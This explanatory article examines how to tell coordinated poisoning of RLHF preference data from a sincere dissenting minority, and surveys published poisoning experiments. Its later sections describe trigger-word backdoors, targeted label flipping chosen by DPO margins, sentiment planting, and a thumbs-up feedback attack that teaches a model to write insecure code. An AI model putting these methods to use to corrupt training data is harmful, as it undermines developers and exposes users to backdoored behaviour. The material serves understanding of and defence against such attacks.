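# Telling coordinated poisoning of preference data apart from a genuine dissenting minority

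## How preference labels train a model

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then learns from example conversations how to answer requests. To teach it which of two competent answers people prefer, developers show people a prompt with two answers, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model toward the picks. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. A labeler is anyone whose choices become training data, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer, or a user who rates an answer.

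Sometimes a small group of labelers consistently chooses against everyone else. Its members may sincerely prefer different answers, or they may be poisoning the data by submitting false choices to change the trained model. A developer has to tell these cases apart to avoid silencing a minority or giving attackers some control over the model. How well anyone can do this depends first on what a label contains and how training uses it.

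### Where the labels come from

Much of the public data comes from paid annotators. To build the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in five countries through a data-labeling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The annotators went through training and attention tests, and each chose the best of four answers at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which Nvidia used two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, which supplied over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers, graded how much better one was, and wrote a sentence or two explaining why.

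Volunteers vote on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1,799,991 such votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The votes exist mainly to rank models, but Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that such open platforms have also helped researchers train reward models, which score answers.

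Ordinary users also provide labels, though they may not realize it. OpenAI said in a May 2025 post that an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, and lists weaker signals that could also be used, such as whether a person comes back the next day. Each of these clicks rates a single answer, so they form preference pairs only if the product shows two answers side by side.

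Released preference data contains little information about the labelers. HH-RLHF, an early and widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets, and it does not link comparisons to the people who made them. Each annotator made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average. Six annotators, about 5% of the total, could therefore have produced close to 9,000, and nobody could group those together using only the released file. PRISM, a later dataset with 1,500 participants, keeps each person's choices separate, but the median participant made only 19 comparisons. In Community Alignment, the median is 67, and 44% of comparisons come with a written reason.

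HH-RLHF and PRISM also have just one labeler per prompt, so neither dataset directly records two people disagreeing about the same pair. This seems to be normal. When *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per comparison, it kept one at random to imitate typical RLHF collection.

Chatbot Arena splits the record differently. The log that Chen and colleagues use has a timestamp and a scrambled voter identifier derived from the network address, but no prompts or answers. The data points that Zhao and colleagues describe have the prompt, both answers, the names of the two models and the vote, but no voter identifier. An investigator can see who voted and when from the first record, but needs the second to see what the vote was about.

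Wang and colleagues deliberately filter out some disagreement. They collect three to five scores for each pair and keep the three that agree best. If those three still lie more than two points apart, they discard the pair; otherwise, they average the three. With five labelers, the scores of one or two dissenters are dropped, while with three, one sharp dissenter can cause the whole pair to be discarded. This is a sensible way to get tidy data, because in their view a wide spread suggests that the task was too subjective or that a labeler missed something. But it also removes a consistent minority without anyone checking what kind of minority it was.

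Public datasets are only a partial guide to company practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that industrial RLHF is closed. Company logs presumably include account and timing data that public releases leave out.

### From a choice to a change in the model

A choice is not yet something a computer can train on. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

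P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

The score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who is judging, so the formula assumes that everyone scores answers the same way. If a person picks the lower-scored answer, the formula treats that choice as an unlikely random outcome and cannot represent it as a difference in taste. Recording each labeler's name in the data does not change this, because the standard training objective uses only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

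In classic RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, choosing its scores so that the observed choices come out as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. If β sets the strength of the penalty, π₀ is the reference model, and π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, then the best possible trained model satisfies

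r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + (a term that depends only on the prompt)

So an answer's score is, up to a constant, how much more likely training has made that answer. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, and in a difference the prompt-only term cancels. What remains is the margin of a preference pair, with y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

m = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

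The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and training lowers its average over all pairs. The loss is small when the model has shifted toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and large when it has shifted the other way.

Training proceeds in small steps, and each pair pushes the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Differentiating the loss shows that the size of this push depends on a weight, σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As training goes on, the weights separate, and the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the model get the largest weights. A pair that the model already orders as labeled, with a margin of 4, has a weight of about 0.02, while a pair that it orders the opposite way, with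 a margin of −4, has a weight of about 0.98.

Suppose 95 of 100 labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and the model can set the margin for this one comparison freely. Training settles where the total weight of the A labels equals that of the B labels. This happens when A's margin over B is log(95/5), about 2.94, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95% for A. Each label for A then has weight 0.05 and each label for B has weight 0.95, so the totals match (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95), and a single B label affects the update nineteen times as much as a single A label. A real model cannot set each margin freely, since the same parameters serve millions of prompts, but the tendency is the same.

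Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as a strength because it concentrates learning on what the model still gets wrong. They found that the model could degenerate without it. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits how much any single label can affect training. But it doesn't shrink no matter how implausible the label looks, so some researchers have designed robust losses that reduce it.

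### Slips, tastes and lies

Sometimes a label contradicts the rest because the labeler made a mistake. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation work. Most of the mistakes the interviewees described were honest ones, made because people got tired or judged the tone of a text from its keywords without reading it properly. When people make mistakes independently, the errors fall on different pairs and largely cancel out with enough labels, but this doesn't happen if everybody misreads the same instruction in the same way.

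Sometimes a labeler disagrees with others because they want something different. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and found many sensible causes, including formatting, personal taste, and whether the model should have refused the request. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement signal and reserves the word noise for lapses and unclear guidelines. The distinction is not always clear, because some people choose without having a settled preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues. Still, a person with a real preference will tend to express it again on similar pairs.

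Sometimes the labeler is lying. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows in experiments that a few flipped labels can be enough to steer a reward model. According to the paper, an attacker can sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, bribe existing annotators, open fake accounts, or infect a user's device with software that submits choices on the user's behalf. The feedback is often anonymous. Preferences also have no correct answer to check against, so a suspicious label may only reflect an unusual opinion. An attacker following a plan will also repeat the same choice for as long as the plan requires.

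Real votes are hard to sort into these three groups, even on a small scale. Zhao and colleagues divide unreliable Arena votes in much the same way, into apathetic, arbitrary (cast on a question of taste) and adversarial. They report that apathetic votes are often indistinguishable from arbitrary ones, and that an adversary can hide by asking open-ended questions on which nobody expects agreement.

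### What "clean" data means

Statisticians have a standard way of reasoning about bad data that does not require knowing why it is bad. They treat what they observe as a mixture:

observed data = (1 − ε) · clean data + ε · corrupted data

Here ε is the contamination rate, the fraction of preference pairs that count as corrupted. The idea goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. His version is pessimistic because the corrupted part can take any form. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains that if ε stays fixed, no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the clean distribution, however much data there is.

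Work on preference data usually considers only one kind of corruption, flipped labels, in which the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) define the mixture this way in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use a simpler special case in which every true preference flips independently with the same probability ε.

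The mixture does not test whether a label is clean. Whoever writes down the model decides what its first term produces, and that counts as clean data. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that some setting of the language model's parameters reproduces the clean distribution exactly, and that flipped labels are very improbable under that setting. A sincere preference that the rest of the data makes improbable fits this description of corruption as well as a mistake does. Their abstract gives "preferring less desirable responses" as an example of noise, which depends on who is judging. They also cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent, but that figure does not separate carelessness from differences in what people want.

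Both papers require ε to be less than one half, a condition that looks harmless but affects which preference the model infers. Suppose 95% of labels favor A. Under the coin-toss model, everyone may truly prefer A, with 5% of labels flipped, or everyone may truly prefer B, with 95% flipped. Both possibilities predict identical data, and only the condition on ε rules out the second. The condition is usually reasonable, but the modeler has to assume it because the labels cannot establish it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is unusually frank about this, calling the true preference distribution "an idealized and inaccessible object in practice".

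### A thousand labelers

In a simple example, 1,000 labelers each judge the same 10 comparisons between an answer A and an answer B. Of these labelers, 950 always choose A and 50 always choose B, so the file holds 10,000 labels, 500 of them for B. The 50 are a consistent minority, a small group whose labels agree with one another and differ from the rest. Their minority share, written α, is 5%. Counting them gives α but not ε, which depends on how many of the labels are corrupted.

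The example is easier to investigate than most real datasets, because everyone judged every item, nobody made a mistake, and the file still shows which labels came from the same person. Even so, the 50 may be dissenters who prefer B or attackers who want the model to produce B.

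## What counts as poisoning and what counts as dissent

Suppose the developer could learn whether the accounts that always choose B express a real preference for it. That would help, but it wouldn't settle what the group is. All 50 accounts could belong to one person who sincerely prefers B. Or they could belong to 50 workers who have no view on the matter and click the right-hand answer every time to finish sooner. Four questions separate these possibilities:

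1. Does the label report what the labeler prefers?
2. Did the labelers act on a common plan?
3. Is each account one independent person?
4. Is the aim to change the model, rather than to answer the question on the screen?

Coordinated poisoning requires a common plan, an aim to change the model, and deceit, either through labels that misreport preferences or through accounts that make a few people look like many. A dissenting minority consists of real people who consistently disagree with the majority and whose labels report what they prefer. They may have talked to each other and may care a lot about what the model ends up doing, but neither makes them poisoners. Some groups are neither poisoners nor dissenters, such as workers who always choose the response on the right-hand side.

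A developer who asked only one of the questions would get some cases badly wrong. Asking only whether the labels are honest would miss one person submitting honest labels from fifty accounts. Asking only whether the raters share a plan would flag professional annotators, who all work from the same guidelines. Asking only whether the accounts belong to different people would miss fifty people who had all taken a bribe. Asking only whether raters want to change the model would flag users who click thumbs-down so that a chatbot will stop flattering them, although the button is meant for that kind of feedback.

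"What the labeler prefers" is also ambiguous. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and still want a chatbot that doesn't flatter. If that person picks the blunt answer, whether the label is honest depends on what the developer asked. The label is false if the developer asked for the more enjoyable answer, but true if the developer asked for the answer the model ought to give. Many interfaces only ask which answer is better, and then either choice is honest. A label misreports a preference when the labeler knowingly gives a false answer to the developer's question.

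### Groups that organize openly

Some researchers treat coordinated changes to training data as a form of labor organizing. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how large a group has to be before it can steer a company's model by agreeing on how to edit its own data. They had gig workers in mind, whose work depends on a platform's algorithms. Let P₀ be the data that people would produce if nobody organized, P* the data that members produce when they follow the plan, and α the members' share of the population. The company then trains on

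P = α P* + (1 − α) P₀

This has the same form as Huber's mixture of clean and corrupted data, with α in place of the contamination rate ε. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members legitimately pursue their own interests where these conflict with the company's. They acknowledge that their results are technically close to research on poisoning attacks.

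Their experiments show how much a group gains by lying. The model read freelancers' resumes and tagged them with skills. The researchers simulated a collective by altering a random share of the 25,000 training resumes, inserting an unusual small dash every 20 words. The collective wanted the model to assign a chosen skill to any resume containing the dash. When it also changed the skill labels on its resumes, it succeeded with fewer than 125 of them, under 0.5% of the data. When it left the labels true and put the dash only into resumes that had the skill, it needed roughly 1% to 5% of the data, depending on how common the skill was. Even then, it could not reliably make that skill the model's top prediction. False labels cut the required group size by a factor of at least two to ten.

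People who label preference pairs usually have less control over the data, since they can only pick one of two answers and can't edit either. If they label honestly, organizing affects who takes part and how much they label, but each label is still a report of the labeler's own preference. Visitors to sites like Chatbot Arena have more control because they write their own prompts. Fifty visitors could add a rare word to prompts on subjects where they truly prefer B's style, leave it out elsewhere, and vote honestly throughout. The model might learn to use B's style whenever the word appears. That would be a backdoor, meaning trained-in behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. Yet every label is honest and every account is a person, so the four-question definition does not count it as poisoning. One way to close this gap would be to treat the prompt as a report too,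 since the developer assumes it is something the visitor wanted to ask.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to say how such a collective differs from a dissenting minority. It assumes that, before the members edit anything, their data look like a random sample of everyone's (the "neutrality assumption"). Anything distinctive about the group's data then comes from the plan, whereas a dissenting minority's data are distinctive entirely because of its members' own preferences. Many real campaigns probably lie in between, because people who organize over how a chatbot discusses their religion are likely to have disliked its answers beforehand. The paper allows for this by letting members differ from the population by up to a fixed amount, and its guarantees weaken in proportion to that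 amount. A developer sees only the total difference and has no record of how much comes from the members' preferences and how much from the plan.

Coordination is also fragile. Karan, Kalle and colleagues found in *Sync or Sink* (2025) that a collective's success rate can fall from 100% to just under 60% when members follow the plan imperfectly. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could drop from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was working on the same model. People who share a preference can choose alike without instructions, so agreement alone is weak evidence that anyone planned it.

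A group can have a fair complaint and still be poisoning the data, and none of this research shows otherwise. If the freelancers in Hardt and colleagues' paper switch their labels, they meet the definition of poisoning even if they are right about the platform. A developer can accept their complaint and still decline to train on the false labels.

### Seven hard cases

Each row of the table gives a different account of who chose B.

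| Who chose B | Honest labels? | Common plan? | Independent people? | Aim to change the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of an open campaign who prefer B | yes | yes | yes | yes | dissent |
| Dissenters who exaggerate, each on their own | partly | no | yes | yes | dissent, with some false labels |
| One sincere person with fifty accounts | yes | yes, one person's | no | yes | poisoning |
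| Annotators whom an outsider pays to choose B | no | yes | yes | yes, the payer's | poisoning |
| A lone prankster | no | no | yes | perhaps | false labels, uncoordinated |
| People who sincerely want harmful answers | yes | perhaps | yes | perhaps | dissent |
| Protesters who mislabel on purpose | no | yes | yes | yes | poisoning |

An open campaign looks the most like an attack, because its members recruit each other and say that they want to change the model. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, describe grassroots movements on social media whose members urge others to interact with content deliberately to change what a platform recommends. If the campaigners prefer B, they are not deceiving anyone and the developer should keep their labels. However, their share of labelers may overstate how common their preference is among users. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's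 users prefer B, and a campaign brings in enough of them to make up 5% of labelers. A developer who wants the model to reflect its users can give those labels less weight without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But if the organizers go from inviting people to rate answers to telling them to choose B whatever they think, members who follow that instruction against their own judgment are misreporting.

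Exaggeration is harder to classify because the same person submits true and false labels. If each of the 50 prefers B on six of the ten comparisons but chooses it on all ten, fearing that the majority will otherwise drown them out, 200 of their 500 labels for B are false. Honest labeling would have given B 3% of the 10,000 labels instead of 5%. The fear may be reasonable. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport under the standard way of combining preferences, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples in which a labeler gains by doing so. As long as each person exaggerates alone, this is misreporting without a common plan. If the 50 agree to do it together, their 200 false labels become coordinated poisoning, while the other 300 still report real dissent. It therefore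 makes more sense to apply the definition to labels than to people. The developer should try to recover the true preferences by asking again, rather than throw out everything the group submitted.

If one sincere person controls fifty accounts, all 500 labels are true, but the number of people is wrong. The file seems to contain 1,000 labelers, 5% of whom prefer B, when it actually contains 951, about 0.1% of whom do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) raises this worry about collective action on music platforms, where an individual who controls many playlists could use a collective's methods for private ends. If the developer can find out who owns the accounts, it can keep ten of the labels and drop the other 490, since the owner is still a dissenter and should count once.

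Paid annotators normally follow instructions. A developer's guidelines may tell them to prefer the shorter answer whatever their own taste, and a label that follows this rule honestly answers the developer's question, though it isn't evidence of what the annotator likes. If an outsider pays the same annotators to choose B, they are still following instructions, but the developer doesn't know about those instructions and misinterprets the labels. Bribes cost money, which is one reason Wu and colleagues limit how many labels their hypothetical attacker can flip. The annotators may not realize anything is wrong if, for example, a supervisor at a contracting firm presents the outsider's instruction as the client's. The labels are then poisoned even though the annotators are innocent, so judging the aim behind the labels means looking at whoever made the plan.

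A lone prankster gives false labels without coordinating with anyone. One labeler who picks B as a joke contributes 10 labels out of 10,000, and Hardt and colleagues argue that a single person has little leverage over a model when data are plentiful. A prankster can matter more where data are scarce. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who posted a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating tech journalists, with himself in first place, and found leading chatbots repeating it within a day. That is probably too fast for retraining, so the chatbots presumably found the page by searching the web, but preference data are similarly vulnerable wherever only one labeler judges a prompt. Pranksters can also act in large numbers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of deliberate poisoning. Microsoft shut Tay down after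 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Such a crowd is coordinated if its members agreed on what to do, but not if they merely found the same thing funny.

People who sincerely want harmful answers are a dissenting minority, because they report their preferences truthfully and without posing as anyone else. A developer may have good grounds for excluding those preferences, but the grounds have to concern the harm, since nobody has deceived the developer. Calling these people poisoners would present a judgment about their values as a claim about fraud.

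A protest that deliberately mislabels data may have a good cause, but its labels are false. *Data Leverage* (2020) lists data poisoning among the ways the public can put pressure on technology companies, and *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) presents it as a rough response to privacy violations and unequal ownership of data. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data from the web. Futurism reported a source's claim that its members work for major US AI companies. Data poisoning is still a minor tactic, at least on Reddit, where Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that it was involved in 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions they identified in posts (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). Protesters could also poison preference labels by agreeing to choose the worse answer, and they would then meet every condition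 for coordinated poisoning. The labels would still be false if the protesters announced the campaign publicly, though they would be easier to find.

### Whether intention belongs in the definition

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines data poisoning as "an adversary intentionally manipulating the training data". One objection is that nobody can observe an intention. A developer has a file of choices and perhaps some account logs. If two groups submit identical files, a definition based on intention doesn't help the developer tell them apart. On this view, it would be better to define poisoning by its effects, for instance as any set of labels that makes the model worse.

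Defining poisoning by whether it makes the model worse has its own problems. People who prefer A and people who prefer B will disagree about which model is worse. Fifty sincere labelers and fifty liars who submit the same labels also have the same effect on training, so a definition based on effects has to count both groups as poisoners or neither. It would also exclude an attacker whose false labels happened to change nothing.

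The objection is right that motives are hard to prove, but only one of the definition's four questions, the one about aim, is purely about motive. Payment records or logins may reveal whether one person runs fifty accounts. Whether people agreed on a plan depends on what they said to each other. A preference is in someone's head, but a developer can look for evidence of it by asking again in a different form, although some labelers turn out to have no settled preference.

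If the definition left out the aim, workers who share answers in a group chat to finish their tasks faster would count as coordinated poisoners, because they have a common plan and submit false labels. The developer would want to remove those labels anyway, so the aim matters more for predicting what a group will do next. Workers who only want to be paid don't care which answer wins, whereas people trying to change the model have reason to concentrate on the pairs that matter most and to adapt when a filter catches them. It seems right, then, to keep the aim in the definition without requiring proof of it before removing labels.

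A developer can remove poisoned data without proof that it did harm, because misreporting preferences and faking identities are wrong regardless of their effect. The developer asked people what they prefer and counted each account as one person. Someone who votes twice in an election has cheated even if their candidate loses badly. The cheating also hurts honest dissenters, because a developer who has found fake accounts behind some of the labels for B will find it harder to believe real people who prefer B.

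This argument is stronger for paid annotators, who have agreed to answer truthfully, than for ordinary users, who may not know that a heart emoji trains a model and can hardly have promised to use it sincerely. Protesters may reply that a company that took their writing without asking is in no position to demand honesty from them. But even if they have done nothing wrong, the developer can't learn what anyone prefers from their false labels, and that is reason enough to leave those labels out. The argument also doesn't justify requiring real names, because a person with one account under an invented name is still one person.

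## What small groups of hostile labelers have been shown to do

In published experiments, attackers who controlled between 0.3% and 5% of the preference data could often change a model in the way they wanted, sometimes with only about a hundred labels. The researchers used open models that they trained themselves, most with about 7 billion parameters, and did not attack any deployed system. Some of the imagined attackers could only write prompts and vote on the answers, while others could read the whole dataset and choose which labels to change.

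### The first experiments, from 2023 and 2024

The earliest experiments used models that are now small and dated, but later work still builds on the experiments' designs. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. Their dataset had 330,000 pairs of answers, each labeled for which was less harmful, and their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels. It picked pairs in which the longer answer had lost but a reward model trained on clean data scored the two answers as similarly safe. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than a clean model did on 73.10% of test prompts, compared with 57.09% when the researchers flipped randomly chosen pairs in which the longer answer had lost. RankPoison was also harder to notice, because it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.41% to 9.90%, while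 random flipping raised it to 13.65%.

Wang and colleagues present the attacker as an annotator, but an annotator who sees a few hundred pairs could not choose which labels to flip this way, because doing so requires access to the whole dataset and a clean reward model.

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model favor one particular answer, and made the test hard by picking the answer that a clean model scored lowest. In a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, was enough for that answer to score at least as high as everything they compared it with. They also trained language models using poisoned reward models. With 1% of labels flipped, the language model gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%.

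These numbers probably overstate the danger for other data. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. They also note that the dataset has many near-identical answers to a limited set of prompts, so each flipped label reinforces the others. In two of their three simulated robot-control tasks, the best attack succeeded only a little more than half the time, even with 10% of the labels flipped.

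An annotator who both writes the prompts and judges the answers can plant a backdoor. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and then marks the more harmful answer as better. The poisoned data was part of HH-RLHF, where the same person wrote the prompts and judged the answers for each pair. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Without the word, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary test would have missed the backdoor.

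Getting the backdoor into the language model itself was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. The attacker's labels train only the reward model, so their influence has to survive a second round of training. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the same prompts in both rounds, which helps the attacker. They needed less poisoned data when they trained for longer or restricted the attack to one subject, such as murder.

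Another risk for developers who download public datasets is that a contributor can add complete pairs, including the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that rewarded praise or criticism of a named target, such as Planned Parenthood, refugees or Shell. These pairs made up 1% of a dataset drawn from Reddit votes and 4.6% of part of HH-RLHF. The researchers also put the poisoned answers among the examples from which the language model first learned to respond. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment became more frequent over three rounds of training and reached at least 10% of answers. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, across six targets, two sentiments and two datasets.

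Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. On HH-RLHF, the models ended up praising each of the six targets in at least 95% of their answers, while in five of the attempts to plant criticism, at most 3% of answers contained the intended criticism. Users would notice the planted praise, because the chatbot would bring up a target such as Shell in nearly every answer.

### When a small share is enough

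DPO has no separate reward model, so a poisoned label acts on the language model directly. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant the same kind of backdoor using DPO. The paper compares this with at least 4% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rando and Tramèr used.

The attackers in the two experiments chose their pairs differently, which may be why DPO looks eight times as easy to poison as PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then used its margins to find the pairs whose flipped labels would affect training most. When they poisoned 0.5% of the data this way, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers to prompts containing the trigger 3.42 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. With pairs picked at random, poisoning 0.5% gave a score of 2.26, and it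 took 4% to reach 3.43. An attacker who can't pick pairs carefully therefore seems to need about as much poison for DPO as for PPO. Careful selection helped much more with DPO than with PPO, where Rando and Tramèr tried a version of it and found little benefit.

An attacker without access to the developer's model might use a similar public model to choose the pairs. This worked poorly in general, because Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with those of Mistral and Gemma. Mistral and Gemma overlapped more with each other, sharing 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%.

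The trigger mattered even more than the selection. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison as much as 25% of the data to make a model harmful, which they call impractical. A trigger probably helps because only the attackers label the prompts that contain it. In the example of 1,000 labelers, 50 always choose B, and the majority outvotes them on every comparison. If the 50 instead write prompts containing a word that nobody else uses, they cast all the votes on those prompts, though they may still supply only 5% of the data.

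Sincere labelers can have the same advantage. If the only labelers who judge answers about a small religion are its members, they will largely decide how the model talks about it.

### One user with a vote button

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with far less power, an ordinary user who can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down but must wait for the model to produce the unwanted answer. They contrast this user with the attackers in *Best-of-Venom* and PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, because attackers in such work can typically control both the prompt and the answer. The user writes prompts that lead the model to make a false statement some of the time, and votes for it whenever it appears.

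The researchers simulated these votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback. Most of their training runs used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data. In the main setup, 200 of 2,000 ratings were hostile. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr accepted the existence of an invented animal, the "wag", in 5% of two-option questions. Afterward it did so in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also learned to write code that skipped a security check, and did so in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

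The false beliefs were shallower than those figures suggest. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering two options, the model went back to its original answer. This was true of both the invented animal and the financial news in runs with up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended use with only 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing what it knows.

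They also say that the attack works comparably under DPO, but judging by their numbers, one user seems to have had a large effect under KTO and a small one under DPO. With DPO, they report 11% for two-option questions about invented things, without making clear whether this is a level or an increase, and 5% for open-ended ones. The same two-option test reached 65% with KTO.

Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5 only to see whether prompts could lead it to produce the unwanted statement, which it did 43% of the time. They could not train GPT-5 on the votes, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI's actual process would have let the votes through. They acknowledge that companies may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't examine.

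They also found that success on the false financial news depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not their share of the total, so having many users seems not to give a large company the protection it might expect. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. A single person could submit all 100 ratings, so someone who counted labelers instead of labels would put the minority share at almost zero.

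On the other hand, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The two results may be compatible. The ordinary ratings that Hillel and colleagues added were mostly about other things, so they did little to counter a false claim about the stock market. Honest ratings of the same claim would have counteracted it. If this is right, a company with millions of ratings is well protected on subjects that many users rate but poorly protected on obscure ones.

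### Working out which labels to flip

Yang and colleagues ask how few label flips an attacker would need to make DPO produce a particular target model. The attacker knows the entire dataset and can flip existing labels but can't add anything.

They answer it for a simplified kind of language model, called log-linear, which describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Let d be the difference between the two answers' lists, preferred minus rejected. The gradient of the DPO loss, which training follows downhill, then takes a simple form for each pair:

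label as given: −β σ(−m) d

label flipped: +β σ(m) d

Here m is the pair's margin before the flip. The change from the first line to the second is β d (σ(m) + σ(−m)). The two weights σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1, so a flip shifts the gradient by exactly β d, no matter what the model has learned so far.

The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. They then have to find the smallest set of flips whose shifts add up to the total needed to reach the target, which is very hard in general. The same mathematics gives developers a minimum number of flips that an attack needs. If the lists of numbers have length at most 1, no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β, so a target that needs a total shift of length G takes at least G/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of flips of a given size can reach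 the target.

Their experiments show that such sets can be found, but not how often they exist. The researchers chose some labels to flip, worked out which target those flips would produce, and checked whether their methods could recover the flips. On 50 pairs from the Reddit dataset, both methods found all seven planted flips, and one method took only about a seventh of a millisecond. Retraining on the flipped labels gave a model about 19 times closer to the target than to the clean model. However, the seven flips made up 14% of the labels, which is a large share. In a separate test, the researchers hid 10 flips among 401 pairs, or about 2.5%.

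In a real language model, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so an attacker could not calculate it exactly in advance. Pathmanathan and colleagues' selection method is a cruder version of the same idea, and it worked on 7-billion-parameter models.

### Outside the laboratory

These studies show what attackers could do under particular assumptions, but they don't establish that anyone has poisoned a commercial chatbot through its preference data. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody has, because companies keep their feedback logs private and a well-designed attack leaves ordinary test scores almost unchanged.

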